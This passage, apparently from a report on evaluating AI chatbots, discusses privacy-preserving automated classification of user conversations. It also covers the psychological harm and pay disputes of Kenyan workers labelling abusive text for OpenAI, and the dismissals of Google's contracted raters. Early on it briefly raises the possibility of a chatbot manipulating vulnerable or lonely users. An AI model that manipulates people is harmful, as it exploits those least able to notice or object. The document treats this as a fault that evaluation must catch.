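Chatterji and colleagues avoided having people read the roughly 1.1 million conversations in their study. Software removed personal information, then language models sorted the messages into categories, such as whether they were for work. The researchers saw only the categories. They checked the models on conversations that were already public.

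That works well for counting topics, but using it to detect manipulation would replace human evaluators with an automated judge whose mistakes in private conversations nobody could see. Checking the judge on public conversations is a poor substitute, because people are less likely to publish the conversations in which they were most vulnerable.

The researchers also left out users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, users who said they were under 18, and deleted conversations. These are sensible protections, but a review with the same exclusions would provide no direct evidence about how the chatbot treats children. It could also miss conversations that users deleted because they found them upsetting.

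Developers can instead pay people to hold conversations that they know others will read, or ask users for permission to read theirs. Both methods protect privacy better. But people may not admit to being lonely when they know others will read what they write, and users who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse. The fault could therefore be more common in ordinary use than in the sample.

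### Data workers in Kenya

OpenAI's contracts with Sama show how evaluating harmful text can hurt the people who do it. From November 2021, around three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that could stop ChatGPT from showing similar text to users. Most of the passages seem to have come from the internet, so the workers were helping to train an automated evaluator more than they were judging a chatbot's replies.

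Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and read internal documents and payslips. All four described being mentally scarred. One said he had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse that took place in front of a child, and called the work "torture". The workers were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions didn't help and were rare because of the pressure to be productive.

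The workers and the company disagreed about much of this.

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

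Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If three workers' figures are right, labellers had two to four minutes per passage, and the most junior took home roughly 5 to 8 cents for each. On Sama's figures, labellers had nearly eight minutes per passage and earned at least 19 cents for each. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and would have limited exposure to explicit material. These protections would be reasonable, but a developer that leaves them to a contractor also needs a way to check whether they exist.

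Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It said it did so because OpenAI's instructions for a separate image-collection project included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Four employees said managers gave them another reason, the bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's moderators for Facebook.

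Ending the contract protected workers from the material but cost them income. Most moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling the company that the labelling "was a way to provide for our families". In January 2023, Sama announced that it would leave content moderation, cutting about 200 more jobs in Nairobi.

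According to Columbia Journalism Review, the reporting on the Facebook moderators led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya, and the affected workers voted to form a union as a result. Those workers moderated social media, so the lawsuit doesn't settle the claims about OpenAI's labelling, but moderators and labellers are exposed to much of the same material.

An automated detector can spare many people from reading such text, but some must still read it to label training examples and to run new tests when the faults change. Developers could reduce the harm by setting firm limits on each worker's exposure and allowing time for counselling within paid hours. In the cost formula, these measures mean fewer judgements per paid hour, so each label costs more.

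### Google's contracted raters

The disputes among Google's raters in 2025 were mainly about pay, job security and the right to complain. Fortune (2025) reports a February complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced workers who discussed their pay. Levario, who led a team of "super-raters", said the company introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. The Alphabet Workers Union argued that Google's parent company should make sure its contractors respected workers' rights.

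More than 200 contract workers who evaluated and improved Google's AI later lost their jobs without warning. Most worked for GlobalLogic, according to Goreja (2025), who summarised an investigation by the magazine Wired. Many of the workers linked the dismissals to their complaints about pay and conditions. At least two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such cases, alleging that they had lost their jobs for organising and speaking up. A company can also cut evaluators because it needs less of their work.

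Google's spokesperson replied that the workers were "employees of GlobalLogic or their subcontractors, not Alphabet", according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025). Google said those companies were responsible for employment and working conditions. GlobalLogic gave no detailed public response at the time. Content moderators elsewhere had meanwhile formed an international union alliance that includes workers from Kenya, Turkey and Colombia.

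Some raters also feared that they had trained their own replacements. Particle News reports that Wired saw internal documents suggesting GlobalLogic was trying to automate the rating work with data from its human raters. Successful automation would make each judgement much cheaper, but the developer would still need people to check the automated rater, especially for faults that were rare in the original ratings.

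Insecure work could make the evaluations worse as well as harm the people who do them. A rater who can't check a medical claim in five minutes is well placed to tell the developer that the timer is too short. But raters who think they could lose their jobs for complaining have a strong reason to guess instead, and the developer will receive a full set of ratings on time with no warning that many are guesses.
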